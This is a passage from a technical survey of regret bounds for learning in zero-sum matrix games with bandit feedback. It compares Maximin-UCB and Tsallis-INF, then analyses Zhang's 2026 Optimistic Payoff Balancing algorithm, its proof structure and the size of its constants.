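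Logarithmic regret relative to the value of a game appeared earlier, in a more abstract setting, in Kosoy's master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Its learner sees the opponent's action and has a set of candidate games with a positive gap. Roughly, a positive gap means that whenever a wrong candidate has at least as high a value as the true game, and its optimal strategy is worse in the true game, playing that strategy produces outcomes that differ from the candidate's prediction by a fixed amount. The gap is zero if the candidates include all small changes to a game with a mixed equilibrium, because the optimal mixture changes slightly when the matrix does.

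### Two games that favour different algorithms

An informed learner can choose between Maximin-UCB and Tsallis-INF, since it can always ignore the columns. Neither bound is better in every game. Ito and colleagues show this with two matrices, where ε is a small positive number:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, ε |
| Row 2 | −1, −ε | −1, 1 |
| Row gap Δr | 1 | 1 |
| Column gap Δc | 1 | ε |
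| Entries below V_pure = 0 | −1 and −ε | −1 |
| Order of the Tsallis-INF bound | log T | log T/ε |
| Order of the Maximin-UCB bound | log T/ε | log T |

Both games have a strict pure equilibrium at row 1 and column 1. (The paper gives the second game's gaps the other way round, but only their product matters for the bound.)

In the first game, the opponent can play column 1 when it predicts row 1 and column 2 when it predicts row 2. Maximin-UCB then never receives the −1, so it has to learn that row 2 is worse from the −ε entry. This takes on the order of log T/ε² observations, and the algorithm loses ε on each. Tsallis-INF draws its row at random, so the opponent cannot match its column to the row. When the opponent plays column 2, Tsallis-INF gains 1 if it draws row 1.

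In the second game, the opponent can hide the weakness of row 2 by playing column 2 in about half the rounds, and loses only ε by doing so each time the learner plays row 1. Tsallis-INF is slow to detect this weakness. Maximin-UCB observes the opponent's column and needs only about log T observations of the −1 entry to detect it.

The 2023 algorithm for two-by-two games does well in the first game, where the smallest gap is 1 − ε. In the second game the smallest gap is ε, and the algorithm's bound contains the term log T/ε³. Ito and colleagues ask whether one informed algorithm could match both Tsallis-INF and Maximin-UCB.

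### Ties and the value of seeing the column

The logarithmic bound for Tsallis-INF requires a strict equilibrium. When the equilibrium has ties, seeing the opponent's column can make the difference between √T and log T. Consider this game, together with a twin in which the two rows are swapped:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The value is 0 in both games, and a learner who knew which game it was in would play the good row. Rewards are +1 or −1, so an entry of 0 gives each with equal probability and an entry of −1 always gives −1. The opponent plays column 2 with probability 1/√T in each round.

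In a game of a million rounds, column 2 comes up about a thousand times. The bad row's average reward is −0.001 and the good row's is 0. Even if the learner played one row throughout, the standard error of its average reward would be 0.001, so a learner who sees only its own rewards can't reliably tell the rows apart. In one of the two games, it plays the bad row at least a twelfth of the time and loses 1/√T on average with each such play, so its regret in that game is at least √T/12.

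A learner who sees the opponent's column can ignore the coin-toss payoffs from column 1. Against column 2, the bad row gives −1 every time and the good row gives +1 half the time, so a few dozen observations are enough to tell them apart. When its confidence bounds hold, Maximin-UCB can receive the −1 only while its bonus for that entry is at least 1, which happens at most 64 times in a million rounds. The small chance that a bound fails adds at most 4 to the expected regret.

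| Rounds T | Reward only: regret in one of the games is at least | Maximin-UCB, column observed: regret is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 83 | 68 |
| 10^8 | 833 | 87 |
| 10^10 | 8,333 | 106 |

Only the opponent's probability changes with T, while the matrices stay fixed. This rules out any polylogarithmic guarantee that covers both games for an uninformed learner. Because V_pure equals V here, the bound also applies to Nash regret, and Zhang cites it to justify assuming that the learner sees the opponent's actions. The bound does not extend to a learner who sees the whole noisy matrix but not the column, because that learner could tell the two games apart within a few dozen rounds. The 2023 lower bound for that learner needs matrices that get closer together as T grows.

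Ito and colleagues conclude that any algorithm must have regret of order √T outside the two cases of their theorem, but this is true of only some games with ties. For example, if both rows of the game are constant, say (0, 0) and (−1, −1), the equilibrium is not strict because the opponent's columns are identical. The learner still faces an ordinary bandit with two fixed averages, so Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret.

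### Controlling both players, and larger action sets

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, assume that one algorithm chooses both the row and the column, and that the game has a unique pure equilibrium. Their simplest method, explore-then-commit, samples every entry equally often and then plays the pure equilibrium of the averages, with regret of order √T. Two refinements drop entries that fail an approximate equilibrium test, and their regret is of order log(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is a gap. In simulations of two-by-two games with 10,000 rounds, the refinements had lower regret than Tsallis-INF. Their bound sums over every entry of the matrix, which gives up to 99 terms in a ten-by-ten game, compared with 18 in the 2025 self-play bound, although Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis call theirs tighter because it avoids a sum over gaps. The lower bound of order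 c1·log T also applies to algorithms that control both players, so no method can beat that order on every matrix. These results do not extend to an adversary, who could refuse to play the columns that the algorithm needs to sample.

Bounds that grow with n or m are of little use when the players have thousands of actions. Ito and colleagues extend both of their results to bilinear games, in which each action is a feature vector and actions x and y give an average reward of x·Ay. With d features for the learner's actions, e features for the opponent's and a strict pure equilibrium, the uninformed bound is of order d·log n·log T/(Δr·Δc), plus n·log n. For 10,000 actions with five features each, d·log n is about 46, but the additional term, which does not grow with T, is about 92,000. The informed algorithm, Maximin-LinUCB, estimates A by regression from all the rewards together. Its regret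 is of order d²e²(log T)²/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive shortfall below V_pure. This bound does not depend on the number of actions. With five features on each side, d²e² is 625, while a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries.

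## September 2026: near-logarithmic regret from played entries in every finite game

In September 2026 Zhang settled the case the 2023 work had left open: games of any size in which the learner sees only its own reward and the opponent's column. The algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing (OPB), extends the small corrections inside a box around an estimated equilibrium to larger games in which the learner knows some columns much better than others.

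The theorem covers every n by m matrix A with entries between −1 and 1. For each such matrix there is a finite number C(A) with

R_Nash ≤ C(A)·(log(eT))² for every T ≥ 1.

The same C(A) holds for every opponent, including one who knows A and the learner's current mixed strategy. Either player may have many equilibrium strategies. The learner does not need to know T, the gaps, or which rows and columns the equilibrium uses. Zhang used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to help with calculations in the proof and to check them.

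OPB plays in runs, each with a planned length H, and sets four numbers at the start of a run:

- ℓ = ln(64nm(H + 1)⁴), which is about 4 ln H;
- ε = 1/√ℓ, the accuracy the learner wants for an entry before it relies on it;
- h = 2ℓ², rounded up, the number of observations that give this accuracy;
- τ, the smaller of √ε and 1/(2n), a threshold for telling real features of the game from noise.

An entry seen c times has the error margin √(2ℓ/c). After h observations this is at most ε.

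### Placeholder payoffs

OPB assigns the highest possible reward, 1, to any entry with fewer than h observations. Once an entry has h observations, OPB uses their average instead. Zhang calls the result the completed matrix.

In the example game diag(2/3, 1/3), the learner's completed matrix starts with all four entries at 1, and the learner mixes its rows evenly. A hostile opponent answers with column 2 until the learner has seen each entry in that column h times. The completed matrix then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1/3), so the learner favours row 2. Column 1 is now the opponent's best reply, and playing it reveals the bottom-left entry.

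The cost of the placeholders is easy to bound. Raising entries can only raise the value of a game, so the completed matrix has a value of at least V. The learner's shortfall from V is therefore at most its shortfall in the completed game, plus the amount by which the placeholder overstates the entry that comes up. That overstatement is at most 2, and it stops after h observations of each entry, so over a whole run it adds at most

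2nmh

to the expected regret. An entry that never comes up adds nothing, so at this stage the opponent gains nothing by withholding a column.

*R-max* (2002), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also covers zero-sum games with several states, already started from a model in which every action in every state earns the highest payoff. The matrix-game UCB algorithm is also optimistic, but its bonuses shrink slowly, never vanish, and add up to order √T. OPB is optimistic about each entry for a limited number of rounds and then drops the optimism entirely.

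The number h could be proportional to log T if the learner knew how much accuracy the game required. Since it does not, OPB lets ε shrink slowly as the runs get longer, so that for any fixed matrix ε is eventually small enough. This raises h to order (log T)², so the placeholders alone add regret of order (log T)².

### A reference strategy inside the optimal set

Next, OPB needs a strategy to make corrections around. The equilibrium computed from the completed matrix is a poor choice when the game has several equilibria. In the example game with row 2 repeated as row 3, a linear program may well return the optimal strategy that puts no probability on row 3, so no correction can lower that probability. Columns can cause a similar problem, since the learner may earn exactly V against a column with one optimal strategy and more than V with another.

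OPB looks for a point well inside the set of optimal strategies. It first takes every strategy that earns, in the completed matrix, at least the estimated value minus 2ε against every column. When all the averages are within their error margins, this region contains every optimal strategy of the true completed game. For a strategy x in the region, let the slack s_j(x) be its estimated payoff against column j, minus the estimated value, plus 2ε. OPB then chooses the x that maximises

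sum over rows of ln(ε + x_i) + sum over columns of ln(ε + s_j(x)).

A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so at the maximum no row's share and no slack is close to zero if it could be larger. More exactly, each of the n + m quantities inside the logarithms is at least 1/(n + m) of its largest value in the region. With the repeated row, rows 2 and 3 get equal shares.

The learner then keeps the rows with probability above τ and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the reference strategy. The other rows get no probability, since even rare plays of a bad row would add up. OPB also marks the columns whose slack is at most τ as binding, meaning that no optimal strategy earns more than the value against them. For any fixed matrix, both selections are correct if the run is long enough. Every non-binding column then gives the learner more than the value, even after small corrections.

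### Choosing the payoff equations

At an optimal strategy, the learner's payoff against every binding column equals the value of the game. The difference between the payoffs against any two binding columns is therefore zero, and the learner can use this fact without knowing the value. OPB picks one binding column as its reference and obtains one equation for each of the others.

Some equations follow from others, and noise can make a redundant equation look independent. OPB ranks the binding columns from most to least observed, judging each by its least-observed entry among the kept rows. The first column becomes the reference, and OPB goes through the rest in order. It accepts an equation only if the equation would remain independent of those already accepted under any errors within the confidence bounds.

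Rock-paper-scissors shows why the order matters. Suppose the opponent has often played paper and scissors but seldom rock, so the learner's error margin is 0.05 for the rock column and tiny for the others. OPB takes paper as the reference, then the accurate equation that sets the payoffs of scissors and paper equal, and last the inaccurate one that sets the payoffs of rock and paper equal. The error in the rock column affects only the last equation. If rock were the reference, it would affect both.

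### Range and direction of the corrections

For each accepted equation l, the learner keeps a coordinate z_l between −1 and 1, starting at 0. Let e_l be the error margin of the column that supplied the equation. The learner plays the strategy nearest to its reference for which the estimated payoff difference in each equation l is 4·e_l·z_l. The range of adjustment is therefore narrower for columns that are better known.

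An optimal strategy has a true difference of zero, so its estimated difference is at most 2·e_l, and the factor 4 puts its coordinate between −1/2 and 1/2. The coordinate can therefore move at least half a unit beyond the optimal point in whichever direction the opponent's play pushes it.

After each round, the learner looks at the column j that the opponent played and makes a projected gradient step:

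z_l ← z_l + 4·e_l·α_lj, moved back to −1 or 1 if it overshoots.

The coefficient α_lj measures how the payoff against column j changes with the estimated difference in equation l. The update requires the opponent's column, which Ito and colleagues had shown to be necessary for polylogarithmic regret over all finite games. The reward updates only the average of the entry played.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the coordinate for rock has coefficient 2/3 for rock and −1/3 for both paper and scissors. If the opponent keeps avoiding rock, the coordinate falls each round until it reaches −1, where the learner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.333, 0.267 and 0.400. This strategy earns 0.067 a round against paper and against scissors, and loses 0.133 against rock. The opponent can exploit the imbalance only by playing rock, and about ten such plays return the coordinate to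 the centre. The learner loses about 0.7 in total over those plays, which is about what it earns in eleven rounds without rock at these probabilities.

The coefficients are themselves estimates, so OPB computes an error margin for each and moves the coefficient towards zero by that amount, or sets it to zero if the margin is larger than the coefficient. Suppose the learner hides two coins, and the opponent picks one and guesses heads or tails. A guess about one coin is no reason to change how the learner plays the other, so some of the true coefficients are zero. If OPB estimated one of these as 0.001 and used it without subtracting the margin, the same small error would act in every round of an epoch, and a long series of guesses about the first coin could push the strategy for the second to the end of its range. Subtracting the margin prevents a coefficient whose true value is zero from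 causing any movement.

### One epoch in the example game

An epoch is a stretch of play during which the learner keeps its estimates, reference strategy and coefficients fixed. As an example, we use the game diag(2/3, 1/3) in a run with H = 2^128, where ℓ = 360 and ε = 0.053. This run is far longer than any real game, but the runs before it make no corrections in this game because of the constants, as explained below. Suppose the opponent has played the two columns about equally often, and the least-seen entry of each column has 7.2 million observations. Both error margins are then 0.01, and we let column 1 be the reference.

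1. The reference strategy is about (0.47, 0.53), well away from the equilibrium (1/3, 2/3), because it only has to be near-optimal to within a few multiples of ε. Both columns pass the test for being binding.
2. The only equation says that column 2 pays the same as column 1. The difference between the columns is (0 − 2/3, 1/3 − 0) = (−2/3, 1/3).
3. The direction of adjustment is (−1, 1). Moving probability u from row 1 to row 2 raises the payoff difference by 2u/3 + u/3 = u. The algorithm allows an equation if twice the error margin times the sum of the absolute entries of this vector is at most 1/2. Here the product is 0.04.
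4. Solving the equation moves the reference strategy to the equilibrium of the average matrix. Suppose that small errors put row 1 at 0.34 instead of 1/3. Since 4·e is 0.04, the probability of row 1 can range from 0.30 to 0.38.
5. The coefficients are the payoffs of (−1, 1) against each column, −2/3 for column 1 and 1/3 for column 2. Subtracting the margins leaves −0.573 and 0.267.

Each play of column 1 therefore raises the probability of row 1 by 0.00092, and each play of column 2 lowers it by 0.00043. The table shows the start of the epoch against an opponent who always plays a best response.

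| Round of the epoch | Probability of row 1 | Opponent's column | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3400 | 2 | 0.0022 |
| 9 | 0.3366 | 2 | 0.0011 |
| 17 | 0.3332 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 18 | 0.3341 | 2 | 0.0003 |

The learner loses about 0.02 in total from the initial error. After that its strategy moves up and down around 1/3, and it loses about 0.00015 a round.

If the opponent plays only column 1 instead, the probability of row 1 reaches 0.38 after 44 rounds and stays there. The learner then earns 0.031 more per round than the value of the game. The epoch ends when the count of the top left entry reaches 32h, about 8.3 million, which takes 2.9 million rounds. By then the learner has earned about 90,000 more than it would have by earning the value every round.

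### The accounting in the proof

The proof follows two quantities during an epoch. For each coordinate l, let N_l be the number of rounds in which the opponent plays a binding column whose true coefficient for l is not zero, and let d_l be the sum of those coefficients over the rounds. Then

V_est = sum over l of e_l²·N_l and U = sum over l of e_l·|d_l|.

Zhang writes V for V_est, which would clash here with the symbol for the value of the game. V_est measures how much the learner loses to estimation errors and to the steps themselves. U measures how lopsided the opponent's play has been, and so how much the learner can gain from it. If the opponent plays column 1 throughout the 2.9 million rounds above, V_est is about 290 and U is about 19,000. If it mixes the columns in equilibrium proportions, d_l is close to zero and so is U.

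Below, K is a constant that depends only on the matrix and may change from line to line. The argument has three steps.

1. **Imbalance pays.** Zhang compares the learner with an optimal strategy whose coordinates have been shifted by 1/4 in whichever direction the opponent's play favours. The optimal coordinates lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and a correction for errors in the equations widens this to at most 3/4, so the shifted point is still within the permitted range. The gradient argument bounds the learner's shortfall against the shifted point, and the shift itself is worth exactly U. Hence the epoch's regret in the completed game is at most Kℓ + K·V_est − U.
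2. **Estimation is cheap unless play is lopsided.** Columns better known than the one that supplied equation l all have the same coefficient for l, as paper and scissors do for rock. The remaining columns can come up only about as often as they had before the epoch started, since the learner would otherwise rebuild its estimates. If N_l is large, most of those rounds must therefore have pushed the coordinate in the same direction, which makes |d_l| large. This gives V_est ≤ Kℓ + KεU.
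3. **The two combine.** Substituting the second bound into the first gives a regret of at most Kℓ + (Kε − 1)·U.

Since ε shrinks as the runs get longer, Kε eventually falls below 1. The U term is then zero or negative, and the epoch's regret is at most Kℓ, which is of order log T, however long the opponent makes the epoch last. This step depends on the order in which OPB picks its equations. If the reference were a poorly estimated column, a long stretch of balanced play between well-estimated columns could add a lot of regret from estimation error, with nothing to offset it.

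The 2023 proof for two-by-two games reached a similar conclusion by counting the rounds in which the opponent could cause regret. That count relied on the game having only two columns, whereas U and V_est can be summed over any number of equations.

### Epochs and restarts

OPB rebuilds its estimates at the start of a run and whenever the count of an entry reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on. At each rebuild it sets every coordinate back to 0 and keeps all its observations. An entry can pass only about log₂(H/h) such thresholds, so a run has at most

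1 + nm·(1 + log₂(H/h))

epochs. For two rows and two columns this allows 17 epochs in a run of 65,536 rounds and 73 in a run of 4.3 billion. With regret of order log T in each of order log T epochs, and the placeholders adding 2nmh, the total for a run is of order (log T)². The probability that some average strays outside its error margin is at most 1/H², so that case adds almost nothing.

The learner does not know T, so OPB starts with a run of 2 rounds and squares the planned length for each new run: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion. Each new run discards all earlier data. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) explains the reason for squaring in ordinary bandits. Multiplying the length by a fixed factor preserves √T bounds but not log T bounds, which need lengths that grow faster.

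Squaring the planned length H multiplies the (log H)² bound by four, so the bounds for all runs so far add up to at most 4/3 of the current run's bound. The current run's planned length may be as large as T², which adds another factor of four. Not knowing T therefore multiplies the bound by about 5.3.

### The size of the constants

The placeholder term is the only part of the bound with an explicit constant. The table lists this term for 2×2 games, next to O'Donoghue and colleagues' published guarantee for matrix-game UCB over the same number of rounds.

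| Planned run | Observations per entry, h | Placeholder term, 2nmh | UCB guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 rounds | 4,982 | 39,856 | 5,045 |
| 4.3 billion | 17,773 | 142,184 | 1.8 million |
| 1.8 × 10^19 | 66,972 | 535,776 | 1.6 × 10^11 |

In the run of 65,536 rounds, the placeholder term exceeds the most the learner could lose in the example game, which is 14,564 if it earns nothing in every round. For a single run planned to last exactly T rounds, the term falls below the UCB guarantee when T is about 11.5 million. Under the actual restart schedule, the learner is by then in a run planned for 4.3 billion rounds, and the term doesn't fall below the guarantee until about 55 million rounds. Using 4√2 instead of the published 2 as the constant in the UCB bound lowers these two figures to about 0.9 million and 7.7 million.

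These crossing points leave out C(A), whose size Zhang does not estimate. The proof requires runs long enough that ε is small compared with every relevant feature of the game, and for shorter runs it uses only the bound of 2H on the regret. The relevant features also include those of all 2^(nm) completed matrices, one for each set of entries that might still hold placeholders.

The example game shows how long this can take. OPB makes corrections in that game only if it marks both columns as binding. If the learner has seen every entry often enough to know it exactly, the slack of column 1 at the reference strategy is about 3.5ε, and OPB marks the column only if that slack is at most τ.

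| Planned run | Reference probability of row 1 | Slack of column 1 | Threshold τ | Loss per round to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.250 | 0.071 |
| 4.3 × 10^9 | 0.528 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.065 |
| 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.500 | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.056 |
| 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.466 | 0.194 | 0.229 | corrections begin |

Column 1 would pass the test only in runs planned for about 10^21 rounds or more. In the three shorter runs, OPB finds one binding column and no equation, so it plays the reference strategy throughout each epoch. An opponent who answers with column 2 makes its regret grow in proportion to T. Over the run of 4.3 billion rounds, the regret is about 280 million, roughly 150 times the UCB guarantee.

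By the end of the run of 1.8 × 10^19 rounds, the regret is about 10^18, while (log(eT))² is about 2,060, so C(A) must be at least 5 × 10^14 even for this small, easy matrix. An opponent can delay the corrections further by letting the learner see the top left entry fewer than h times. That entry then keeps its placeholder value of 1, which raises the slack of column 1 above 5ε, so the column also fails the test in the run of 3.4 × 10^38 rounds.

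This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how regret grows in a fixed game as T increases. Zhang chose the thresholds to make one proof work for all matrices, and a practical version would need much smaller ones, as in the experiments of Maiti and colleagues. Zhang reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how OPB behaves with other settings.

The paper also gives no worst-case bound of order √T, and the published thresholds rule one out. A counterexample for a run of length H is the matrix diag(1, √ε), which depends on H through ε. By the same calculation, the slack of column 1 is about 1.9·√ε, above the threshold τ = √ε that applies in long runs. OPB therefore again plays a fixed strategy, and an opponent who responds with column 2 gains about 1.9ε in every round. Since ε is 1/√ℓ, the regret over the run is of order H/√(log H), which is almost linear in H. OPB has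 no safeguard like the switch to UCB in the 2023 algorithm for two-by-two games.

The paper also has no matching lower bound. The second logarithm in (log T)² comes from two places in the analysis, the size of h and the number of epochs. An algorithm that avoided both would have regret of order log T, but Zhang does not say whether such an algorithm is possible in games with a mixed equilibrium.
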